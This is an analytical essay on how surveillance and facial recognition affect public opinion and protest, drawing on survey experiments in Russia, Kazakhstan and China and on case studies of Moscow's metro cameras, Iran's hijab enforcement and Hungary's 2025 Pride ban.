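Findings differ on whether people accept surveillance because their institutions work badly. Earlier research on China's social credit systems, which reward and punish people and firms for their conduct, found that about 80 per cent of respondents approved of them. Many saw them as a way to fill gaps left by weak institutions. Karpa and Rochlitz expected to find the same elsewhere, but in their four online surveys, people satisfied with public services were more likely to support the digital archive. In Russia, a recent good or bad experience with a government office made no difference to support.

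Service quality was not randomly assigned, so these are correlations that a third factor, such as general contentment, could explain. The two findings may also concern different kinds of failure. Someone cheated by a company may want the state to keep a blacklist, while someone whose tax office loses letters has little reason to trust it with more data.

People who approved of their country's direction were also more likely to support the archive, as were Russians who got their news mainly from state-controlled media. Support for surveillance seems to draw on trust that a government already has, much as cameras in China reassured people only in cities where trust in the authorities was high. Russians who relied on state media were more supportive to begin with, but the protest example reduced their support about as much as it reduced other people's.

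### Silence in Kazakhstan

Most of these experiments asked people for opinions, but *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa 2026) measured whether people refused to answer. In November 2023, 5,025 people in Kazakhstan took an online survey. Before the political questions, some read a reminder that the government might have access to information about their online activity, some read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the rest read ordinary instructions.

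The survey then asked whether people were justified in joining protests for political change or helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and whether Russia was justified in invading Ukraine. The question about protests was especially risky, because mass protests in January 2022 had ended in fighting that killed hundreds of people.

Around 30 per cent of people chose "prefer not to answer" even without a reminder. The reminder raised this by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the question about protests. It had no effect on a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week. A short text therefore produced a small chilling effect, even though the survey attached no consequences to the answers.

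The assurance about encryption made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. Respondents may also not have believed the assurance, because in 2019 the government had briefly made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic.

The reminder had the most effect on people who followed foreign media. Their refusal rate rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Without the reminder, they were the most willing to answer, so it mainly deterred people who would have answered.

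When some people decline to answer, the remaining answers can distort the picture of public opinion. By Karpa's figures, 37 per cent of people who gave an opinion on the invasion without a reminder called it justified. Among those who had read the reminder, the share was 40 per cent, because fewer people were willing to criticise the war. The difference is small and may be due to chance. If it is real, a government that relied on such a poll would see more support for the war where people felt more closely watched.

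### What people hide from pollsters

Researchers can see when respondents refuse to answer, but when respondents falsify their preferences, as Kuran described, their answers look the same as honest ones. Nicholson and Huang's *Making the List* notes that 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents expressed a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government in a 2018 survey. This figure could reflect devotion, fear or a mixture of the two.

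A list experiment lets people express a dangerous opinion without revealing it. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements and a sensitive one. Since chance decided who saw which list, the difference between the averages is the share who agree with the sensitive statement:

share who agree = average count with four statements − average count with three

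If the averages are 2.1 and 1.5, the difference of 0.6 means that 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody can tell which individuals they are. Agreeing with all four statements or with none does reveal a person's view, so researchers pick harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject.

In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used both methods in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in June and November 2020.

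| Statement | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed according to the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95 per cent | 65 to 70 per cent |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90 to 94 per cent | About 65 per cent |
| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 85 to 89 per cent | Just over 50 per cent |

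Direct questions overstated support for the Communist Party by an average of 28.5 percentage points according to the article's introduction, and 25.5 according to its conclusion. Both figures are much higher than those in other research that Carter and colleagues cite. An analysis of 21 studies found an average overstatement of 14 points in authoritarian regimes, and a similar experiment in Russia found 7 points for Vladimir Putin.

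The lists also revealed much more fear than direct questions did. Nearly 40 per cent agreed that fear of the consequences would keep them from protesting. When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those who had ruled out protesting gave fear as their reason, or about 5 per cent of the whole sample.

Ethnic minorities seem to have concealed their views the most. When asked directly, they were more likely than the Han majority to say that they supported Xi, but in the list experiments, their support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. If this is right, ordinary surveys are least reliable for the people whom the Chinese state watches and punishes most.

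Carter and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit on real support, because some respondents may still have worried about being monitored online. That is plausible, but careless respondents may also lose count more easily on a longer list, which would make support look too low. The researchers who produced the Russian figure later published a cautionary note about using the method to measure popularity in autocracies.

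Other estimates for China vary widely. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used four list experiments in an earlier web survey. Hickel's blog post *Support for government in China*, which collects such results, gives the paper's estimate of confidence in the national government as 66 per cent. The post's other figures for trust in national leaders or the central government range from 62 to about 90 per cent. The questions and samples differed, so no single estimate is very reliable. Most of the studies find less support than direct questions do, but all find majority support.

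### From an answer to an action

Preference falsification is a serious problem for the finding that Chinese people were more satisfied with the government in places with more cameras, because the cameras may have made them more careful about what they told interviewers.

Safe answers distort experiments less than ordinary surveys. People who always give the safe answer turn up in every group, so they do not create a difference between groups. The comparison is biased only if the text itself changes how honestly people answer. A paragraph about repression may frighten some readers into professing support, in which case the experiments understate how much people dislike political surveillance. Chen and Zhan adjusted for how often each respondent had avoided sensitive questions, and their results hardly changed. Experiments could also overstate the dislike if respondents guess what the researchers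 hope to find and answer accordingly. Fear should affect British polls less, but their results probably also depend on whether a question mentions thieves or protesters.

It is less clear how long the effects last, because respondents answered within minutes of reading the text and none of these experiments included a follow-up survey weeks later. Chen and Zhan accept that opposition could fade into resignation or grow as surveillance spreads. Outside surveys, people also hear the government's side. Earlier research found that Chinese people who learned about social credit from state media became more supportive of it.

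Approval of surveillance is also a poor guide to behaviour. Karpa points out that 60.6 per cent of people in China say the government should have the right to monitor emails and other online exchanges, compared with 31.6 per cent in Kazakhstan, yet self-censorship appears to be more common in China. People may approve of surveillance as a way to cope with it. The Chinese figure also comes from a direct question, so some of that approval may be self-censorship.

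These experiments also did not establish that learning about misuse makes people deny a government's right to rule. A Russian who turns against a digital archive may still accept the state that proposed it. A huge audience learned much the same information outside a survey through the Henan scandal, but the nationwide protests came only months later and were mainly about lockdowns.

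## Cameras against protesters in Russia and unveiled women in Iran

Rulers care more about how people act once the police can identify them by their faces than about what people say of surveillance in surveys. Russia and Iran have both tried to identify people who break political rules in public. In Moscow, the police used metro cameras against protesters, and open protest in the city has become rare. In Iran, the authorities tracked women who went out without a headscarf, and by 2026 many more women were going out without one than before the tracking began.

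### Sfera in the Moscow metro

By September 2017, more than 3,000 cameras in Moscow had live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist. The city added recognition cameras to the metro in spring 2018, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Glukhin v. Russia*. The International Press Institute reports that the metro's system, Sfera, operates in every station. Sania and colleagues describe Sfera as a payment system that the city introduced to modernise the metro, but OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, treats it as a recognition system for the police. They may disagree because riders can also pay their fares by face.

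Sfera draws on records from public services, local administration and passport databases. Its developers trained it partly on data from an app for doxxing, or publishing people's private details so that others can harass them. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data limits keeping and sharing such data, but these limits do not apply to the police or the intelligence services.

Russian police have used facial recognition both before and after protests. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist whose case had caused a public outcry. Officers found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. By his account, they used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, collected recordings from the stations he had passed through, and several days later used live recognition to find and arrest him.

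Russian police were already detaining people after protests, with or without cameras. OVD-Info counted 219 such cases in 39 regions in 2018, mostly one or two people per event. In 2020, when people in the Khabarovsk region protested against the arrest of their governor, it recorded 121 later detentions in about five months, almost twice as many as at the protests themselves. The practice reached Moscow in 2021. These counts include people the police identified by other means, so they don't show how much cameras contributed. But police with good recordings can detain people after they have gone home, which takes away the protection that the marchers in Leipzig had in 1989, when there were too many of them to stop at once.

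In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the police also began detaining people in case they protested. OVD-Info counted at least 141 of these preventive detentions using facial recognition that year, including 37 on Victory Day in May and 43 on Russia Day in June, according to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*. More than half of the detentions were on these two public holidays. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022) reported that police told some of the people they stopped in June that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin". The Moscow Times (2022) reported that police released those detained in the metro without charge by the end of the day.

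The evidence that cameras found these people comes mainly from what officers said. According to Biometric Update, Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and officers had indicated to 28 of them that they had been identified by biometrics. Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist, told the International Press Institute that the police who held him for several hours did not know why they were holding him, only that Sfera had flagged him. His news outlet worked out that the system was using a photograph the outlet had posted on Telegram to announce his release from an earlier detention. Before that detention, he had been covering an anti-war demonstration, not taking part in it.

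Sania and colleagues say that the 141 people were in effect detained for having taken part in protests. OVD-Info's category is worse for the state's procedural legitimacy because it covers people whom the police expected to protest, whether or not anyone had planned a protest. Someone the police punish for marching can stop, but a person on a holiday bulletin has no way to comply, except perhaps by staying off the metro. By the end of 2022, OVD-Info had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits asking Russian courts to declare the use of Sfera and the detentions unlawful.

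### The Glukhin judgment

Glukhin took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In July 2023 the judges held unanimously that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life and his freedom of expression (Court press release, *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor*, 2023). Because his protest had been peaceful and endangered nobody, they found that processing his data was "particularly intrusive" and did not meet the "pressing social need" required to justify such an interference.

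The judgment does not ban facial recognition outright. Cocito (2024), in a commentary on *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the Court objected to the police using it on protesters without detailed rules and adequate safeguards, which the Court considered most important for live recognition. A government with a better statute might therefore be able to do something similar. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Russia left the Court's jurisdiction in September 2022, and that the judges could still rule only because the events happened before then. The judgment therefore matters mainly as a precedent for countries that are still members. It also bears on Beetham's test of legality, because the Russian police broke European rules in 2019 that Russia had agreed to, whatever its own law allowed.

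### Conscripts, migrants and burglars

The authorities later found other uses for the cameras. Human Rights Watch (2022) reported that Moscow police were using the metro system to find men for the draft, and that people already on file as protesters could become convenient targets. In October 2022 Sfera wrongly flagged Yulia Zhivtsova, an activist, as a draftee, using a picture that police had taken after detaining her at an anti-war protest. The officers released her but charged her with discrediting the army because she had "no to war" tattooed on her palm. Russian activists later told The Insider that when a conscript appealed against his call-up, the enlistment office could pass his details to the city as an alleged draft dodger, and the cameras would then flag him. A procedure meant to protect citizens from official errors could therefore lead to their arrest. In August 2026 the interior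 ministry said that it had used "the newest technology" in a metro raid in which police detained about 140 foreigners, according to Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*.

Moscow's government defends the system as a way to fight crime. The mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said it had identified more than 30,000 criminals and that car thefts, robberies and burglaries had fallen to a small fraction of their earlier level, according to *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*, an August 2026 article on the state news site Vesti.ru. He gave the police most of the credit but said they could not have managed in so large a city without modern technology. Sobyanin was heading the ruling party's election list at the time, so he stood to benefit from the claim, and car theft may have fallen because cars have become harder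 to steal. But the claim is probably partly true, and people may accept the cameras because they are glad to have fewer burglaries. Russians in Karpa and Rochlitz's survey experiment were also much more willing to approve of surveillance aimed at vandals than at protesters.

### Did the cameras reduce protest?

No published study seems to have separated the effect of Sfera from the other dangers of protesting in Russia. In March 2022 the government introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army, as well as penalties for discrediting it. By mid-June the police had detained more than 15,000 anti-war protesters. The 141 preventive detentions that OVD-Info counted in all of 2022 amount to less than 1 per cent of that number. Protest would probably have declined even without facial recognition cameras.

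The cameras may still have had an effect out of proportion to the number of arrests. Most of the people they flagged had protested or reported on protests before, so they were more likely than most to turn up first and encourage others. Detaining a few dozen of them on days when a crowd might form takes little police work and could prevent a larger protest. Stories about such detentions also warn other people that the police can find them. If Kuran is right that people wait for others to act first, both effects would matter. But testing this would require comparing Russian cities with and without facial recognition, much as *AI-tocracy* compares Chinese prefectures.

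### From patrols to text messages in Iran

Iran made the headscarf compulsory in the early 1980s. From the 2000s the Guidance Patrol, usually known as the morality police, stopped women in the street and detained those whose dress it considered improper. On 13 September 2022 the patrol detained Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, in Tehran, and she died three days later. The authorities said she had died of natural causes, but a UN-mandated investigation concluded that she had died from physical violence in custody, as Gulf News reports.

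Her death set off the Woman, Life, Freedom protests. MERIP, a Middle East research group, reports an estimate by the urban sociologist Azam Khatam that at least two million people in 160 cities took part. Because security forces were watching the main streets closely, organisers called people out in their own neighbourhoods. This made it easier to escape but hid how much support the movement had. Security forces killed more than 500 people, and a UN committee cited credible reports of more than 550 deaths, including at least 68 children.

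After that, every street patrol risked causing another death and another uprising. Cameras and phones let the state confront a woman without sending an officer to seize her. The authorities had announced facial recognition to monitor women's dress in the summer of 2022, before Amini died, so the protests sped up a change already under way. By 2025, according to Blout, a historian of Iranian media, the authorities had cameras at main junctions, shopfronts and university entrances, and used drones to look for uncovered hair in Tehran and the south. Police also used devices that intercept phone signals to help identify who was present, and could combine this information with camera footage and government databases. In an account Blout put together from two real cases, a woman walked through a historic square with her headscarf around her neck. Within fifteen minutes she received a text message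 telling her to correct her clothing, and her father received one too.

Cars were easier to monitor because they have number plates. Police officers and approved members of the public who saw an unveiled woman in a vehicle could report the plate, place and time through an app called Nazer. The system sent a warning to the car's registered owner, who risked a fine and the loss of the car. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport. Because owners could be penalised for what their passengers wore, many drivers for the ride-hailing service Snapp refused to pick up unveiled women. Restaurants, shops and pharmacies that served them also faced fines and closure. The state thus used penalties to make drivers and shopkeepers enforce the veiling rule, whereas the Stasi seldom had to force its informers.

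Iranian authorities said that in three months of 2023 they sent a million text messages about unveiled women in cars, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. Women kept uncovering their hair, and MERIP's article, finished in June 2025, described an unprecedented number, in the millions, defying the rule. One was Neda, a 23-year-old in the religious city of Qom, who had always believed in the hijab but changed the way she wore it because she was angry at constant policing of her dress.

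Parliament had meanwhile tried to strengthen enforcement. A 2024 law provided for heavy fines, up to ten years in prison for repeated violations, and the use of AI to identify women without a headscarf, including in their own cars. It never took effect. MERIP attributes this to President Masoud Pezeshkian, who warned that the law would further alienate an already discontented population, while Gulf News says the Supreme National Security Council intervened. Both accounts suggest that Iran's leaders could have identified more women but feared the consequences of punishing them.

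### Bluff or working system?

Outside observers disagree about how much of this technology worked. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "panopticon bluff" for a state that gets people to obey by making them believe it can see everything. The panopticon was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the bluff fails when people can see the system's limits, and they give camera enforcement in Tehran as an example. Blout notes that experts still argue over whether the authorities used facial recognition during the 2022 protests, although she thinks it has clearly spread since.

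Leaked contracts show that the purchases, at least, were real. Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026), in *Eyes of Iran*, an investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories and its partners, report that in August 2019 the Russian company NtechLab licensed its FindFace software to an Iranian start-up. Another Iranian company, Kama, later took over the deal. The head of Kama belongs to the Revolutionary Guards, the armed force that answers directly to Iran's supreme leader. Kama then sold the software on, partly through shell companies:

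| Buyer or intermediary | Date | Price at the time | What the contract covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPO, a supplier that hides state purchases | November 2020 | About €80,000 | Searching recorded images and video for any of 100 million faces |
| BPO and a second shell company | August 2021 | About €180,000 | Live recognition on 200 cameras |
| City of Mashhad | Not stated | About €65,000 | Facial recognition, with no time limit |

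An internal document from Kama confirmed that the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry used FindFace. A promotional video from 2021 shows the software at a Tehran metro station, circling each passing face and estimating the person's age, sex and mood. The software can also list the people someone regularly meets. Russian authorities have used the same product to track journalists and supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, so the software is unlikely to explain why the results differed between the two countries.

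These documents show that Iran was not just pretending to have facial recognition, but they give much less evidence of how widely it was used. The largest contract for live recognition covered 200 cameras, which might be enough for some metro stations but not for a country of about 90 million people. The figures for speed and accuracy come from sellers, and the investigation does not count how many women or protesters the software identified. Iran may also have made other purchases whose records did not leak, including from the Chinese companies that Blout mentions.

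The text messages suggest another way to reconcile the evidence, which is that the state was bluffing more about punishment than about what it could see. The messages gave women, or the owners of the cars they were in, the exact place and time of an offence, so recipients had good reason to believe that the state could see them. But over time they learned that in most cases little happened next, and better cameras could not have done much to change that.

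### The uprising of January 2026

In late December 2025, merchants and others at Tehran's Grand Bazaar began protesting over the cost of living after the currency crashed. Within two weeks the protests had spread to all 31 provinces and become marches to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the protests the largest since 1979 and say cameras could not stop millions of people from joining. A database of known dissidents is of limited use against a movement that starts with shopkeepers protesting over the economy.

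The security forces ended the uprising by shooting people, mostly on 8 and 9 January. AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) and RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* both say that thousands were killed, and the latter adds that some reports speak of tens of thousands. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, and Abdelilah and Métézeau say that early estimates suggest more than 30,000 deaths within 48 hours. They do not explain the basis for that figure, and nobody could count freely in Iran at the time. The four sources agree only that at least thousands died.

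It is unclear what part the cameras played. Protesters clearly thought they mattered, because many hid their faces, and in the north-eastern town of Shirvan a crowd cheered as a man climbed a pole and smashed one. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, told Forbidden Stories that he assumed FindFace was running, since the government needed everything it had. He added that the software can search old recordings, so the police can arrest people later, when the streets are calm. Both points are reasonable inferences, but there appears to be no documented case from 2026 of the police using facial recognition to find someone who had marched. In a case from the earlier protests, security forces used ordinary footage from a bank's camera, which showed a man called Mansur handing out leaflets, to trace his 13-year-old daughter, Hasti. They went to her school to arrest her. She was seriously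 injured while the intelligence service was pursuing her.

### Uncovered hair in wartime

Israel and the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had long demanded strict enforcement of the hijab. The next day the Revolutionary Guards texted Iranians that they would treat any action that disrupted security as cooperation with the enemy. The state can threaten everybody without identifying anyone, and after January people had good reason to take the threat seriously.

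The same state largely stopped enforcing its dress code. RFE/RL reported that by the summer, patrols had mostly disappeared from the big cities. One woman in her forties recalled visiting a finance office with her hair uncovered. An employee at the entrance asked her to put on a headscarf and told her she could take it off when she left. State television sometimes showed unveiled women. Mansoureh Shojaee, a women's rights activist, took this as propaganda suggesting that the government would tolerate women's uncovered hair if they accepted its rule. If she is right, the government hoped to gain some acceptance during a war by giving up a rule that many people rejected.

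The easing was partial and insecure. Officers still told women to cover their hair around the shrine in Mashhad. A singer, Parastoo Ahmadi, was sentenced to 74 lashes for performing without a hijab, and the authorities closed at least seven Tehran cafés and restaurants on a single day in July. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) describes how a division over whether and how to enforce the rule had reopened during the war. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* reports that Tehran's prosecutor announced a new "moral security" office with 12 judges in August, and that BBC Persian had reported the morality police were reappearing. By September the head of the judiciary was demanding a crackdown, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*.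 Yet AP found that month that women in Tehran were wearing crop tops and that leaders feared a public backlash.

MERIP was describing mass defiance before Israel's first attack in June 2025, so the war does not explain why women stopped obeying. But it probably explains much of the later easing, because it gave officials a strong reason to avoid a conflict at home as well. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician and the new supreme leader's father-in-law, said "wartime conditions" kept them from dealing with the headscarf as they ought to.

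### Why identification was not enough

A camera deters people only if they expect something bad to happen after it identifies them. Suppose that *N* people break a rule and that the state can punish at most *K* of them, or dares to punish no more than that. Even with perfect identification, when *N* is larger than *K*,

chance of punishment = K / N

If the state can punish 10,000 people, each offender's risk of punishment is one in two when 20,000 people break the rule and one in 200 when two million do. Each additional offender makes the others safer, so defiance can spread quickly once it starts, much as in Kuran's account of 1989.

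Iran's figures from 2023 give a rough idea of the risk of punishment. For every 500 messages they sent, the authorities confiscated one car and referred about two people to the courts. Some people must have received several messages, so the risk for each person was somewhat higher, and many also paid fines, but punishment was far from certain. In Moscow, by contrast, the police were looking for a few dozen known people on a given holiday and had enough officers to detain everyone the cameras found.

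The kind of offence also matters. A protest needs many people in the same place on the same day, so the police can weaken it by removing a few organisers or making the first arrivals nervous. Iranian women did not have to coordinate, because each could uncover her hair alone, on any day. In public, they could also see for themselves that many others had done the same.

Iran's failure had little to do with false positives, which are central to the calibration dilemma. Most of the women in the pictures were unveiled, and the state had trouble because it correctly identified too many people. The limit on punishment was also political, not only a shortage of judges and police. Many countries use speed cameras to fine millions of drivers a year, and Iran already had the plates and phone numbers to do something similar. AI could make such fines even cheaper to issue and so raise *K*. But the new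 head of the Basij, the Revolutionary Guards' volunteer militia, told his commanders to handle the headscarf without harming internal cohesion.

The limit was low partly because so many people rejected the rule. In Beetham's terms, the rule had a legitimacy deficit. Even religious women like Neda rejected it, and the leadership was divided over it. Pezeshkian said, "You can't create belief in people through force." A government can gain support by punishing a minority for breaking a rule that most people accept, but it makes millions of new opponents if it punishes millions for breaking a rule their families also reject. It is harder to say how Russians regard the rules against protest. The survey experiment suggests that many dislike surveillance of protesters, but disliking it is much easier than joining a protest, and few enough people joined for the police to handle them.

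Blout concludes that no surveillance technology can control people once enough of them resist. Events in Iran in January 2026 contradict part of that conclusion. Resistance was far more widespread than in Moscow and the cameras failed to prevent it, but the government survived because its forces were willing to kill thousands of people. Iran's leaders were evidently willing to carry out a massacre to stay in power, but not to enforce the headscarf. Hungary's ban on Pride marches also failed against a large crowd, but its government had to face competitive elections and could not have shot the marchers.

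According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the forces that put down the uprising included foreign Shia militias. If so, the regime relied partly on foreigners to shoot Iranians. A ruler can use foreign fighters to depend less on his own people without any AI, and surveillance made little difference to whether these militiamen would fire.

The women's success could still be reversed. A woman in her sixties told CNN that she did not think the authorities could make girls wear headscarves again, but that people had thought the same during the revolution. If a calmer or more confident government brought back enough force to frighten most women into covering their hair, few would still refuse, and the police could use cameras to find them. The police could also search recordings from the years when nobody seemed to be enforcing the rule.

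## Hungary's facial recognition law against Pride marches

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify anyone who joined one. Budapest Pride, an annual march for the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) people, then drew the largest crowd in its history. Less than ten months later the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost power after 16 years. A similar threat seems to have deterred protesters in Moscow, but in Hungary it may have backfired. Hungary is a better place than Iran to test this, because it has published polls on the ban and an election that the government could lose.

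### A law passed in a day

In February 2025 Orbán told the organisers of Pride "not to bother preparing" for that year's parade. Members of parliament submitted the bill on 17 March, and parliament passed it the next day. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, the government had members submit the bill to avoid its own duty to publish drafts for consultation.

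A 2021 law had restricted under-18s' access to content "depicting" or "promoting" homosexuality or gender change. The new law built on it by banning any assembly that displayed such content and making attendance a petty offence. *Hungary* (2025), by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, reports fines of up to €500 and says Orbán's party, Fidesz, justified the law as protecting children's rights. In April a constitutional amendment put children's right to protection and moral development above every other right except the right to life.

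*Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025) describes the penalties to a UN expert. The state could collect a fine as if it were a tax after 30 days, even during an appeal, and nobody could do community service or go to jail instead of paying. Organisers of a banned assembly risked up to a year in prison, and so did anyone at a demonstration who covered their face, which is the simplest defence against cameras.

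Protecting children could at most explain the ban on marches, not why the same law extended facial recognition to every petty offence, including jaywalking.

### How the police could identify a marcher

Hungarian police had been able to use facial recognition in criminal investigations since 2015, and for petty offences punishable by jail since 2024. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, explains in its *Legal analysis* that a state register holds biometric templates (numerical descriptions of faces) made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences. Most adults are already in the register, so the system needs no special watchlist.

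In the standard procedure, two forensic experts must independently agree on a match. For petty offences, the police can use a faster procedure called automatic comparison:

1. The police open a case and send a still image, which may come from their own video of a demonstration.
2. The software turns the face into a template and compares it with the register.
3. It returns codes for the five closest matches.
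4. The police use the codes to get the photographs and decide which person, if any, is the suspect.

If the five matches are five different people, at least four of them are wrong. A search for 100,000 marchers would then produce at least 400,000 wrong candidates, though some people would appear more than once. A police officer has to eliminate all the wrong candidates by eye, and they are on the list because they resemble the suspect. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked how often the system led to wrongful identifications, the police said they did not collect such data. Officials also refused to disclose the software's name, accuracy, speed or capacity.

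### What EU law forbids

The EU's AI Act prohibits the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with three narrow exceptions, such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. EDRi argues that Hungary's law permits what the Act forbids. Whether that is right depends mainly on how quickly the police can identify people. The Act counts identification as real-time if it happens without significant delay, and under the European Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Hungarian police can apparently open a case during a march and connect directly to the system, so they could identify people who were still marching.

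The argument is convincing about what the law allows, but less so about what the police would do. If they waited until the evening to identify marchers, this would probably count as "post" identification, which the AI Act treats as high-risk but does not prohibit. This distinction should matter little to someone deciding whether to march, since a fine that arrives a week later costs just as much. The AI Act's strictest rule therefore leaves much of the chilling effect in place.

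A government could also object that the prohibition covers criminal offences, while attending a banned march is only a petty offence. EDRi replies that EU courts consider an offence's nature and penalty, not just its label. It adds that organising a banned march is a crime in Hungary, and that a search for organisers would scan everyone else's face too. EDRi's position seems right, because otherwise people suspected of trivial offences would have less protection than people suspected of serious ones.

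The Glukhin judgment is a more useful precedent because it also covered the later use of recordings. It was based on Russia's lack of detailed rules and safeguards. Hungarian law names the procedure, but it does not require a judge's approval or limit how many people the police can include in one case.

### The march of June 2025

The police applied the ban inconsistently. They allowed a small rainbow march on 17 May 2025, then banned a larger one with the same agenda less than two weeks later. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, overturned that ban, but the police issued new ones until the court upheld one.

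Budapest's liberal mayor, Gergely Karácsony, tried to get around the law by making Pride a municipal event. The police still banned it, and Orbán warned of legal consequences for anyone who took part. People marched anyway on 28 June. Estimates of the crowd range from around 100,000 in a PBS headline to 200,000 in *Hungary holds first post-Orban Budapest Pride march* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) and the organisers' 350,000 to 400,000, reported in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026). None of these reports explains how the crowd was counted, but Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* describes the march as the largest Pride in Budapest's history.

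The authorities announced that they would not fine participants, probably for political reasons. The government faced an election the next spring and would have gained little by fining 100,000 people. The authorities may instead have lacked the means to process so many cases. When the Civil Liberties Union asked what the police would do if facial recognition identified thousands of demonstrators at once, the police said only that they could merge related cases. But this explanation is less likely because Hungary had made its fines easy to collect.

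There is no public evidence that the police ran the recognition system on the crowd. They could legally do so only after opening a case, and they announced that they would not open any against participants. Still, Hungarian police film almost all demonstrations, and their secrecy about the software makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they used it.

The state did pursue the organisers, whom it could identify without facial recognition. Prosecutors charged Karácsony on 28 January 2026, according to ma.hu's *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben a Budapest Pride szervezése miatti ügyben* (2026), and sought to fine him without a trial, according to B.T.'s *Anklagere dropper sigtelse mod borgmester for prideoptog i Budapest* (2026). They also charged Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised a Pride march in the southern city of Pécs in October 2025. The police had banned that march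 partly because of a pink triangle, a symbol of the Holocaust's LGBT victims.

On 21 April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 restrictions broke EU law. The ban on marches depended on those restrictions, so prosecutors concluded that organising Pride was no longer a crime (Benics, 2026, *Vége a Budapest Pride-ügynek, ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergellyel szemben*). They dropped the charge against Karácsony on 4 June and also dropped the one against Buzás-Hábel. The ruling was about the content of the 2021 law and did not decide whether the police could use facial recognition on demonstrators.

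### A new government with the old powers

By then Orbán had lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, a former ally who led the centre-right Tisza party. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), from a Polish foreign policy institute, gives preliminary results with a record turnout of 79.5 per cent:

| Party | Share of the vote | Seats (of 199) |
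|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53 per cent | 138 |
| Fidesz and its ally | 38.4 per cent | 55 |
| Our Homeland (far right) | 6 per cent | 6 |

Tens of thousands of people joined Budapest Pride on 27 June 2026. *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride* (Spike, 2026) reports that the police authorised the march and provided security, although parliament had not repealed the ban. Magyar said that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the same rules, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026).

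If Magyar was right, the law left the decision to the police. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Civil Liberties Union, told Czene he suspected that the police followed the wishes of whoever was in power. They could have cited the EU court's ruling as their reason for allowing the 2026 march, but they said only that they had found no grounds for a ban. If police decisions depend on what the government wants, they are a poor basis for procedural legitimacy even when they favour the marchers, because the next government could want the opposite.

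In October 2026 parliament removed the wording about homosexuality and gender from the 2021 restrictions, as Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports. The ban on marches relies on those restrictions, so it probably has little left to prohibit. But the power to use facial recognition for petty offences comes from separate laws. In June six civil society groups had asked the government to repeal that power and hold a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). There appears to be no report that parliament has repealed it, so the power may have outlasted both the government that introduced it and most of the ban it was meant to enforce.

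### Did the threat backfire?

The claim could mean that the threat brought more people to the march or that it helped to defeat Orbán. There is much better evidence that the law as a whole, including the ban, enlarged the march. At least 100,000 people probably came in 2025, when the government tried to stop Pride, and the crowd seems to have been smaller in 2026, when a new government allowed it. Heat kept some people away in 2026, but many of the 2025 marchers had probably come to defend the right to march and no longer needed to.

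Hungarians have become more accepting of gay people. Ancsy (2026), in *Republikon Intézet*, reports survey data in which the share who thought gay people should be free to live as they wish rose from 37 per cent in 2017 to 49 per cent in 2025. This helps explain why the ban was unpopular, but the change was too gradual to explain the sudden record crowd or the smaller one that followed.

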